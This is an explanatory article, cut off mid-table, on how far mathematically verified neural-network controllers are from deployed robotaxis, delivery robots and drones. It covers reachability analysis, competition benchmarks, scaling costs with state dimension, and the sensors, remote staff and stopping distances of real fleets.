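# How Far Verified Learned Controllers Are from Deployed Autonomous Robots

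## What a proof about a learned controller says

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a machine's situation into steering, thrust or braking commands. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its commands imitate those of a conventional controller or score well in simulated trials. Researchers have trained such networks to fly drones, drive cars and control legged robots, often with very good results. But a network can also react badly to a tiny change in its input, and it is hard to predict when this will happen by inspecting its numbers.

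Since the late 2010s, several research groups have written software that proves mathematically that a particular neural network keeps a particular machine within stated limits. Each proof applies to a set of equations that describes the machine. How useful the proof is for a drone over a suburb or a delivery robot on a pavement depends on exactly what it establishes and under which conditions.

### The closed loop and the guarantee

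In control engineering, the plant is the machine that a controller acts on. The plant model is the set of equations describing how the machine moves in response to commands. For a car on a straight road, the equations link position to speed, speed to acceleration, and acceleration to the pedals. The numbers that the equations track make up the state, and the state dimension is how many of these numbers there are.

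The controller and the plant model form a closed loop. The network receives the state and issues a command, the command changes the state, and a fraction of a second later the network receives the changed state. Errors can build up. For example, a braking command that comes slightly late leaves a shorter gap for the next command to work with.

A proof needs four more ingredients. The initial set, *I*, is the range of starting states for which the proof is to hold. The disturbance set, *E*, contains the outside pushes that the model allows for at each step, such as gusts of wind. The horizon, *T*, is the number of control steps that the proof covers. The specification is the exact statement to prove, such as "the distance never falls below a given value". Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

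next state = state + δ × (*F*(state) + *B* × *u*(state) + *e*)

Here *F* is the plant's own motion, *u* is the network, *B* describes how commands enter the motion, *e* is any disturbance from *E*, and δ is the time step. A safety guarantee then has this form:

*For every starting state in I and every sequence of disturbances from E, the modelled system stays out of the unsafe states at every step from 0 to T.*

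The statement is very strong when its conditions hold, because it covers all of the infinitely many starting states in *I*, with no exceptions and no probabilities. The guarantee does not apply after step *T*, or if the machine starts outside *I*, meets a stronger gust than *E* contains, or moves differently from *F*.

### One reachability step by hand

Simulation can't cover infinitely many starting states one at a time, so verifiers work with sets of states. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the initial set. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe.

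The reachable set usually can't be computed exactly. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If this set contains no unsafe states, the proof succeeds.

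Most methods for verifying learned controllers repeat two steps, described in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan). The verifier first bounds the commands that the network can issue from any state in the current set. It then uses the plant model to propagate that set under all of those commands, and the resulting set is the starting point for the next round.

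An invented controller with a single neuron is small enough to work through on paper. A car follows another car that drives at constant speed. The state has two numbers, the gap in metres and the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks, in metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds the network outputs an acceleration of

−2 × max(0, closing speed − 0.05 × gap)

so the car brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds a twentieth of the gap. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Let the initial set be a box, with gaps from 40 to 42 m and closing speeds from 2 to 3 m/s.

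The verifier first bounds the network's output. The difference inside the ReLU is smallest for the slowest closing speed and the widest gap, 2 − 0.05 × 42 = −0.1, and largest for the fastest closing speed and the narrowest gap, 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 1. The ReLU turns the negative value into 0, so the command lies between −2 and 0 m/s². The verifier then bounds the plant's next state. In 0.1 seconds the gap shrinks by 0.2 to 0.3 m, which gives a new range of 39.7 to 41.8 m. The closing speed changes by a tenth of the command, so its new range is from 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 to 3 m/s. The verifier repeats these calculations on the new box to get the next one.

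| Step | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Bound on the command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 42 | 2 to 3 | −2 to 0 |
| 1 | 39.7 to 41.8 | 1.8 to 3 | −2.03 to 0 |
| 2 | 39.4 to 41.62 | 1.6 to 3 | −2.06 to 0 |

These boxes are correct but loose. The upper limit of the closing speed stays at 3 m/s because the calculation pairs the fastest approach with no braking, even though the network brakes hardest at that speed. After one step, the true range of closing speeds has narrowed to 2–2.82 m/s, while the computed range has grown.

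Suppose the specification requires a gap of at least 28 m for 50 steps, or five seconds. The lower limit of the box drops by 0.3 m per step and falls below 28 m at step 41, so the method cannot prove that the controller meets the specification. The controller does meet it, because even the worst starting state, a 40 m gap closing at 3 m/s, leaves about 30.5 m after 50 steps.

One common remedy is to cut the box into pieces. For starting states that close at 2.5 to 3 m/s, the command lies between −2 and −0.8, and the upper limit of the closing speed after one step falls from 3 to 2.92 m/s. Another is to carry formulas instead of plain intervals from step to step, which preserves the link between fast approach and hard braking. Akinwande and colleagues call the interval method concrete reachability and the formula method symbolic reachability. They use symbolic reachability, which is tighter,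 only at the steps where concrete reachability fails. Both remedies take more computing time, and the time needed for cutting rises quickly with the number of state variables.

When the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, a real trajectory may or may not reach them. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) then simulates the system from 1,000 random starting states. It returns "unsafe" if a run reaches an unsafe state, with that run as evidence, and "unknown" otherwise. "Unknown" means that the over-approximation is too loose to prove safety and the simulations found no failure.

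*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a spacecraft-docking problem for which no participating tool proved the full specification. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew until it was useless. One tool proved the specification after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of danger, and a proof may succeed partly because the initial set is small.

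### Adaptive cruise control

The same competition supplies a more realistic example. One car follows another on a straight road, and a network controls the follower's acceleration. The plant model has six state variables: position, speed and acceleration for each car. Speed is the rate of change of position and acceleration the rate of change of speed. Acceleration itself lags behind the command according to

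rate of change of acceleration = −2 × acceleration + 2 × command − 0.0001 × speed²

where the last term stands for air drag. The network receives five numbers: the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the follower's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It has five layers of 20 neurons and one output, a layout that comes to 1,821 trained numbers, and it issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

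At the start both cars drive steadily, within these ranges:

| | Lead car | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the specification requires the distance between the cars to stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. This is stricter than requiring only that the cars not collide.

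In the starting state with the smallest margin, the lead car is at 90 m and the follower is at 11 m, moving at 30.2 m/s. The cars are 79 m apart and the rule requires 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, which leaves a margin of 26.72 m. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the specification, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. One of them, immrax, did so under the slightly different assumption that the network updates its command continuously.

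The benchmark's equations allow a rough check of how much this establishes about the network. The lead car is faster at first, so the gap widens for about 1.4 seconds before it begins to shrink. If the follower ignored the braking car and held 30.2 m/s, the distance after five seconds would still be about 67 m, well above the required 52.28 m. It would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car after a little more than ten. To break the rule within the five seconds, it would have to accelerate steadily at roughly 0.9 m/s² toward a braking car. The proof therefore rules out that behavior for every state in the initial set, but it does not show that the network brakes when it should.

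Tran and colleagues analysed a harder version in 2020, with the same distance rule and a network of the same shape. The cars started 59 to 62 m apart, which left a margin of only 6.3 m in the worst case, and the lead car braked with a command of −5 m/s². On a simplified plant model without the drag term, the tool proved safety when the lead car started at 27 m/s or more and found violations below that speed. With the drag term restored, it found violations across the whole range of lead speeds tested, from 24 to 30 m/s. At 30 m/s the drag term changes the acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s². The team, which had trained the network on the simplified model, called the result surprising and concluded that a simulation model never quite matches the real system.

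This result shows that the guarantee's weakest condition is the accuracy of the plant model. A designer can choose the initial set and the horizon, but the model has to match a physical machine, and no calculation inside the model can confirm that it does. Althoff and colleagues describe a partial solution called conformance checking, in which engineers record the real machine's behaviour and widen the model's uncertainty until the model covers every recording. The proof then applies to the machine to the extent that the recordings are representative of its behaviour.

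### Testing, robustness proofs and monitoring

Proof of this kind is easy to confuse with three other activities that also go by names such as verification or assurance.

Testing runs the system from a finite number of starting states. It needs no over-approximation and can use the real machine and sensors, but it may miss rare failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small switching system 5,000 times from random starting points, and only 6 runs entered one of its four operating modes. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that an exhaustive method found quite easily. Falsification can improve the odds by using an optimiser to steer the simulations toward failure. Chen and Sankaranarayanan judge it the more successful approach in industry, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

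Other proofs concern the network alone. A typical robustness proof shows that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. Tools for such problems have their own competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These problems have no plant, and therefore no feedback, so the networks can be far larger. Tran and colleagues reported that their tool could analyse the robustness of image networks with more than 100 million parameters, while the cruise controller in the same paper had 100 neurons. However large the network, a proof about it alone does not show that a vehicle stays safe. For example, a proof that the cruise network never commands more than 1 m/s² would not show that the car keeps its following distance, since a steady 0.9 m/s² is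 enough to break the rule.

A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks a learned controller's commands while the machine operates and replaces unsafe ones. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) observe that existing closed-loop proofs are mainly done at design time, and they recommend online checks as a complement. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) applies runtime monitoring to a cruise control network much like the one above.

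### Four measures of distance

A fielded robot is one in routine commercial or public service. Its operator normally defines an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the robot is meant to operate. This domain corresponds to *I*, *E* and the plant model in a proof, but operators describe it in terms of streets, rain and daylight, while a proof requires intervals and equations. The cruise control proof covers follower speeds between 108 and 108.7 km/h, whereas an operational design domain for motorway driving would have to include every speed from a standstill in a traffic jam upward.

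Four measures describe the gap between verified controllers and deployed robots. Two of them are state dimension, which is the number of variables the plant model tracks (six in the cruise control example), and network size. Increasing either one makes a proof require more computation.

The horizon is how long the guarantee lasts, which here is five seconds. Some proofs have no such limit because they rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) certifies a cruise controller without any time limit, but for a simpler problem in which the lead car moves at constant speed and the model tracks only relative distance and relative speed.

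Perception is the process that turns information about the world into the network's input. Tran and colleagues describe a follower with a radar, but their equations leave out the radar and give the network the exact distance. End-to-end verification would cover the whole closed loop, from sensor input to the machine's motion.

The environment is everything around the machine that can affect it. In the cruise control benchmark, it consists of one other car, which stays in its lane and brakes with a command of exactly −2 m/s². There are no gusts, slopes or wet patches, and no third vehicle cuts in.

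## What commercial drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles run

The cruise controller described above follows a single car along a straight road for five seconds. Commercial automated cars and trucks, pavement delivery robots and drones complete whole trips among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. They differ in speed, software and how easily they can reach a safe stop, all of which affect how hard it would be to prove anything about them.

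### Robotaxis

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, had about 4,000 of them in October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027. It was serving 15 US cities at the time (*Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes for each city, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays estimates that Bloomberg compiled in September. The San Francisco region had more than 1,200 cars across over 330 square miles, while Tampa had a few dozen across 50 square miles. These service areas are the geographic part of Waymo's operational design domain.

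California's regulator publishes quarterly data on robotaxi trips. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures for July to September 2026. The average ride covered 4.25 miles (6.8 km). The data doesn't include speed, but assuming an average of 15 to 25 mph, such a ride lasts 10 to 17 minutes, which is 120 to 200 times as long as the five seconds in the cruise control proof. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state during the quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger. A safety guarantee would have to cover these miles too, because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian.

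The cars keep to posted speed limits, so their top speed depends on the road. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. A year later, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways over failures in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week, but for now only on ordinary streets, where speed limits are lower.

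Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, which together cover up to 500 metres around the car (Waymo, 2024). A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser beams. The previous generation, fitted to Jaguar cars, had 29 cameras and 5 lidars, according to Electrek. The new system first carried public passengers in the Ojai, a purpose-built vehicle that Waymo introduced in May 2026 (*Welcoming riders in the Ojai*).

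Waymo (2026) says the new camera sensor has 17 megapixels, so if all 13 cameras use it, one set of images contains about 221 million pixels. The cruise control network receives just five numbers, including the exact distance to the car ahead, which a robotaxi has to work out from its sensor data. Waymo argues that it needs several kinds of sensor because each copes with different conditions. Radar, for example, still works when heavy rain or fog blocks a camera's view.

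### From hand-written rules to learned driving

For about two decades, most developers built automated vehicles as a chain of separate modules. One located the car on a map, others detected nearby objects and predicted where they would go, and the last ones planned a path and turned it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers could debug or replace one module at a time, but they had to write rules for unusual situations by hand, and city traffic produces too many of these situations to list. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's move away from this design.

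In end-to-end learning, developers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving decisions. The term refers only to training, so a system described this way may not have been verified end to end. Developers typically first train the network to imitate recorded human driving, which makes it competent in common situations. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth driving, to improve how it handles rare events, many of them simulated.

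According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla has gone furthest in removing hand-written code. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rules with a single network that turns camera images into vehicle commands. Version 13 processes video about 36 times a second. Version 14 is roughly 30 times as large as version 12 and also takes in sound to detect sirens. Nebot and Berrio Perez give no absolute size for any of these networks. Tesla's customers must supervise the software by watching the road and being ready to take over. The company has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025.

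Waymo's system has more internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned components:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data into a set of objects, such as cars and pedestrians, with information about each.
- A *vision-language model*, a network that handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, it can signal that the car should take another route even though the lane is clear.
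- A *world decoder* takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car.

The full-size versions of these networks are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. It gives no parameter counts for either size.

Waymo trains all three components together, so its system differs less from Tesla's than it first appears. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes this case after an interview with Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO. Dolgov said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's encoder therefore learns its own description of each object instead of filling in fields that a programmer chose.

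Learned descriptions make verification difficult because the plant model, initial set and specification in a proof all refer to named variables such as distance and speed. Waymo's software also produces explicit objects and road layouts alongside its learned descriptions. Engineers can compare these with the real scene to check, for example, whether the encoder missed a pedestrian. A single network that turns pixels into steering has no such intermediate output to check unless the developers add one.

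Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs both retain some separate checking. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This layer sits between the network and the vehicle, as a runtime monitor would. However, Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning, so it is probably not simple enough to analyse easily. Waymo's description does not specify how much of the layer is hand-written rules.

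NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, pairs a large network called Alpamayo with a conventional rule-based system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, an evaluator tracks confidence in the network's driving and switches to the rule-based system when confidence drops. The evaluator would not switch if the network made a mistake while confidence stayed high.

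*AutoE2E* (2026) presents a deliberately small model for driver assistance and robotaxis and compares it with planners of about 4 and 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table compares the sizes of these networks with that of the verified cruise controller.

| Network | Parameters | Relative to the cruise controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 1,821 | 1 |
| AutoE2E, parts trained for driving | 1,448,582 | about 800 times |
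| AutoE2E, complete | 79,906,522 | about 44,000 times |
| Smaller of the two planners compared with AutoE2E | about 4 billion | about 2.2 million times |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo | about 10 billion | about 5.5 million times |

Nearly 98% of AutoE2E's parameters belong to the part that turns six camera views into an overhead representation of the scene. A verifier could leave that part out and assume its output is correct, but the remaining network would still be about 800 times as large as the verified one.

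Frequent updates also make verification harder, because a proof applies to one fixed set of parameters and each new version would need a new proof. The carmaker Rivian, for example, records interesting events from its customers' cars, uses them to retrain its driving model and sends the new version to the fleet over the air.

### Remote staff

Robotaxis also depend on remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff, and their answers are the most detailed public account of the practice. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, said about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

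A Waymo car contacts a remote human agent when it meets an ambiguous situation. The agent may answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to the centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A full answer takes seconds, which is too slow to prevent a collision, so the car has to handle emergencies by itself. McNamara said the software resolves most of the questions it sends before an agent replies.

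Other companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote specialists can advise Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. If nobody answers a truck's request, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, also limits its staff to guidance. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph.

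All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The California data gives a partial answer for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. In February, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 per car. At the later California rate, each car would have needed help almost once a day.

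Remote advice matters for verification because it enters the closed loop from outside. The companies say that their software rejects dangerous suggestions. Markey's office cites a case that casts doubt on this, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave incorrect information. Federal accident investigators examined the incident. A proof about the whole system would have to allow for wrong answers from the agent, or show that the onboard software always catches them. Leaving remote staff out of the model would make the proof easier, but the proof would not cover the moments when a car has asked for help, which are also likely to be when it is furthest from the conditions its developers planned for.

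### Pavement delivery robots

Pavement robots carry food and groceries over short distances. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that Starship Technologies, an established operator, is moving 1,200 robots from more than 60 college campuses to cities. The move makes the robots' surroundings harder to cover in a proof, because cities have more road crossings and a wider mix of people than campuses, where paths are limited and there is little through traffic.

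Coco Robotics has built more than 1,000 robots, which have together travelled over a million miles. These figures come from *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026), which the trade site Zag Daily published as partner content. That is roughly 1,000 miles per robot so far, less than an average Waymo car drives in a week. Operators of pavement robots therefore have far less driving experience for estimating how often rare failures occur.

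In October 2026 the delivery platform Deliveroo began introducing Coco's robots in Britain, starting at Canary Wharf in London. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, reports that the robots are meant for short, low-margin urban journeys, while human riders concentrate on longer ones. The agreement covers both pavement and on-road robots. The robots also need people nearby, and Musa describes how a London company, Tyred, swaps their batteries, cleans and repairs them, stores them overnight and responds to emergency call-outs.

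### How each machine can stop

A machine's stopping distance gives a rough idea of how much a proof about collisions has to cover. If a controller takes a time *t* to react at speed *v* and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, the machine travels

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose a pavement robot moves at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s². It stops within 1.3 metres, in 1.25 seconds. A car with the same reaction time that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres and 2.4 seconds to stop from 25 mph, and 85 metres and 5.3 seconds from 65 mph, a typical freeway speed. At 65 mph, the car needs about 65 times as much clear space as the robot, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The speeds, reaction time and braking rates are round numbers for illustration, not company figures, but the pattern does not depend on the exact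 values.

The robot's proof therefore only has to show, over little more than one second of motion, that the robot detects an obstacle within a metre or two and brakes. Once the robot has stopped, it can stay stopped, so its stationary states form an invariant set and the guarantee that it won't drive into something has no time limit. Detection is still difficult at any speed, since a camera can miss a child or a low kerb. Stopping is also much less useful if the robot is halfway across a road.

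A car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. A safety proof for a freeway car has to extend until the car is out of traffic, even if it first stops in a lane, so the proof needs assumptions about how the drivers behind will behave.

Drones are harder still in one respect, because they cannot switch off in the air. A multirotor, the common type with several upward-facing propellers, has to keep producing thrust even to hover. Without thrust it falls almost 5 metres in the first second. Its only lasting safe state is on the ground, and to get there it needs a clear landing spot and a controller that works all the way down. Its plant model is also more complicated. A simple model of a slow wheeled robot can use four numbers, two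 for position and one each for heading and speed. The standard multirotor model has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and wind affects all of them directly or indirectly. However, a drone flying above the rooftops meets far fewer obstacles than a robot on a busy pavement, so its surroundings may be simpler to describe for most of the trip.

The table lists one machine of each kind, with the illustrative stopping figures from above. The drone entry describes a generic multirotor, not a particular company's product.

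| Machine | Surroundings | Typical trip | State variables in a simple model | Emergency manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi (about 4,000 cars) | Public streets in 15 US cities; freeway rides paused since November 2026 | 4.25 miles on average in California | 4 or more | Brake: 16 m and 2.4 s from 25 mph, 85 m and 5.3 s from 65 mph; on a freeway, then leave the lane |
| Coco delivery robot (more than 1,000 built) | City pavements and road crossings | Short urban delivery | 4 | Brake: 1.3 m and 1.25 s from walking pace |
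| Multirotor delivery drone | Low-altitude airspace with wind; people and buildings near the landing point | Limited by one battery charge | 12 | Hover while power lasts, then land on clear ground |

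## State dimension and network size

The standard multirotor model has 12 state variables, and no model in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition for neural network control systems has more. The competition report by Sasaki and colleagues is a good guide to what closed-loop verifiers can handle, because all four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) ran on the same server and worked on the same problems. Each of the 12 benchmarks had a plant model, one or more trained networks and at least one specification.

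The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Each takes at most 12 numbers as input and sends at most 6 commands to the plant. The table lists nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | Proved |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 128 | Proved |
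| TORA (a cart on a spring), first network | 4 | 300 | Proved |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 500 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | Proved only for half the range of starting velocities |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | Proved |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | Proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | Specification violated |

Difficulty does not depend on dimension alone. The docking problem has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues say this nonlinear specification is why the problem was not solved in full. The airplane also has twelve state variables, but its controller violates its specification, so the quadrotor is the only system of that size with a proof.

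### The twelve-state quadrotor

The quadrotor benchmark models a multirotor with four propellers, using the standard twelve state variables. Its equations describe a 1.4 kg rigid body under gravity and thrust, with no wind or air resistance. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the thrust and the turning forces for roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward tilt). If it takes all twelve state variables as input, the network has 9,347 trained parameters, about five times as many as the cruise controller.

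The drone has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there, over a five-second horizon. The specification does not limit sideways drift, and there are no obstacles.

At the start, each position coordinate lies between −0.4 and 0.4 metres and each velocity component between −0.4 and 0.4 m/s. The three angles and three rotation rates are exactly zero, so only six of the twelve state variables start with any uncertainty. A real drone constantly tilts to correct its position, so it would almost never be moving at 0.4 m/s while perfectly level and not rotating.

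The tools differed widely on this problem:

- CORA proved the specification for the whole initial set in 33 seconds.
- CROWN-Reach also proved it, but took 3,466 seconds, or almost an hour. It cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and analysed them in parallel.
- JuliaReach could not prove it for the full initial set, although its simulations indicated that the controller was correct. It succeeded in 10 seconds when each of the six starting intervals was 100 times narrower, from −0.004 to 0.004.
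- immrax has no result for the quadrotor.

The smaller initial set is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so it fills one part in 100⁶, or one in a trillion, of the original. Covering the original with boxes of that size, at 10 seconds each, would take a single machine about 317,000 years.

### Why cost grows with dimension

The cost of cutting a set into smaller boxes depends on how many variables the verifier has to cut. If it cuts the range of each of *n* variables into *k* pieces, the number of boxes is

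*k* × *k* × … × *k* = *k*ⁿ

Halving the width of the boxes in six dimensions multiplies the work by 2⁶ = 64, and halving it again brings the total factor to 4,096. If all twelve variables of the quadrotor had a range, a single halving would multiply the work by 4,096.

Choosing carefully which ranges to split can avoid some of this computation. CROWN-Reach split each of the three position ranges into eight pieces and the forward velocity range into two, and left the other two velocity ranges whole, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have produced 262,144 boxes and taken about ten days at the same rate, instead of an hour.

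A better description of the set can make cutting unnecessary. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose polynomial formulas in shared parameters preserve links between variables, such as the one between tilt and sideways acceleration. Many operations on these sets take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so doubling the dimension might multiply the work by eight, for example, instead of squaring it. This explains how CORA could handle the quadrotor without cutting the set. But the formulas are still approximations, and CORA also has to cut when they become too loose, as it did on the navigation benchmark, which has only four state variables.

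Methods that store a number at every point of a grid need memory that grows exponentially with the state dimension. A grid with 100 points per axis has a million points in three dimensions, a trillion in six and 10²⁴ in twelve. At four bytes per point, the six-dimensional grid takes 4 terabytes and the twelve-dimensional one takes 4 trillion terabytes.

### CLIPPER: bounding plant and network together

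Verifiers that check a network on its own can handle larger problems largely because they use bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). The verifier bounds each neuron's output from below and above with linear functions of the neuron's input, then combines these bounds layer by layer into linear bounds on the whole network. If the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases and processing many of them in parallel.

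Plant equations do not fit directly into this scheme because they contain terms such as speed × cos(heading), which depend on several variables at once. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, makes them fit in four steps:

1. It lays a grid over the range of the variables in each nonlinear term and computes upper and lower bounds at the grid points.
2. It places one flat surface above all the upper bounds and another below all the lower bounds. The term now has linear bounds, as a neuron does.
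3. It links the network and the bounded plant terms into one graph that repeats for every control step, and propagates bounds through the whole graph.
4. Where the result is too loose, it splits either the range of a state variable, at any step of the horizon, or the input range of a neuron. It chooses the split that it estimates will tighten the final bound most.

The quadrotor's forward acceleration includes the term −9.81 × sin(pitch). For pitch angles from 0 to 1 radian (57 degrees), the closest pair of parallel lines enclosing the sine curve is 0.060 apart, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.59 m/s² in the acceleration. Splitting the range in half reduces the gap to at most 0.021 in each piece and the uncertainty to at most 0.21 m/s², about a third of the original. However, splitting each additional variable doubles the number of pieces again.

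Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks as the 2026 one. It solved ten, proving six of the eight specifications that hold and computing reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools in the comparison could settle the quadrotor or the docking problem. CORA came closest to CLIPPER, solving eight problems. The table gives times for CLIPPER and CORA on nine of the problems.

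| Problem, in discrete time | State variables | CLIPPER (s) | CORA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA, first network | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | Inconclusive |
| Airplane (reachable set only) | 12 | 14.6 | Inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
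| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

These results are not directly comparable with the competition's. In the competition, the plant moves continuously between control steps. Akinwande and colleagues used a discrete-time version, in which the state jumps from one step to the next as if its rate of change stayed constant in between. This changes the system enough that two TORA specifications and the single-pendulum specification, which hold in the competition's version, fail in discrete time. CORA verified the quadrotor in continuous time but not in discrete time. The hardware also differed, with the competition using a 64-core server and CLIPPER running on a desktop workstation with a mid-range GPU.

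CLIPPER is slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems, in which a vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, which fits a rotated set badly. For example, the smallest such box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. The next step treats this extra area as reachable, and CLIPPER compensates with more splitting, which takes time.

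The tests also indicate that, for networks this small, most of the error comes from the plant equations. CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks, because splitting a state variable always had a larger predicted improvement. On the unicycle problem, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could switch between active and inactive during the first pass, so the network was almost linear over the set being analyzed. Faster methods for bounding networks would therefore not be enough to verify the quadrotor. Much larger networks, which these benchmarks do not include, could account for more of the error.

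### Training a network to be easy to verify

A developer can also make the proof easier by changing the network. The navigation benchmark tests this with two networks of the same shape, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Each one steers a simple robot with four state variables. The robot starts at rest within a square 0.2 units wide and must avoid a square obstacle 1 unit wide and be in a goal region after six seconds.

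The standard network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which evaluates one state at a time. The robust network's training algorithm represented the uncertainty around each state as a set and adjusted the weights according to the network's response to the whole set. This training favours networks that give similar commands in similar states, so the verifier's bound on the commands stays narrow, which keeps the next reachable set narrow too.

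The competition results show a large benefit:

| Tool | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
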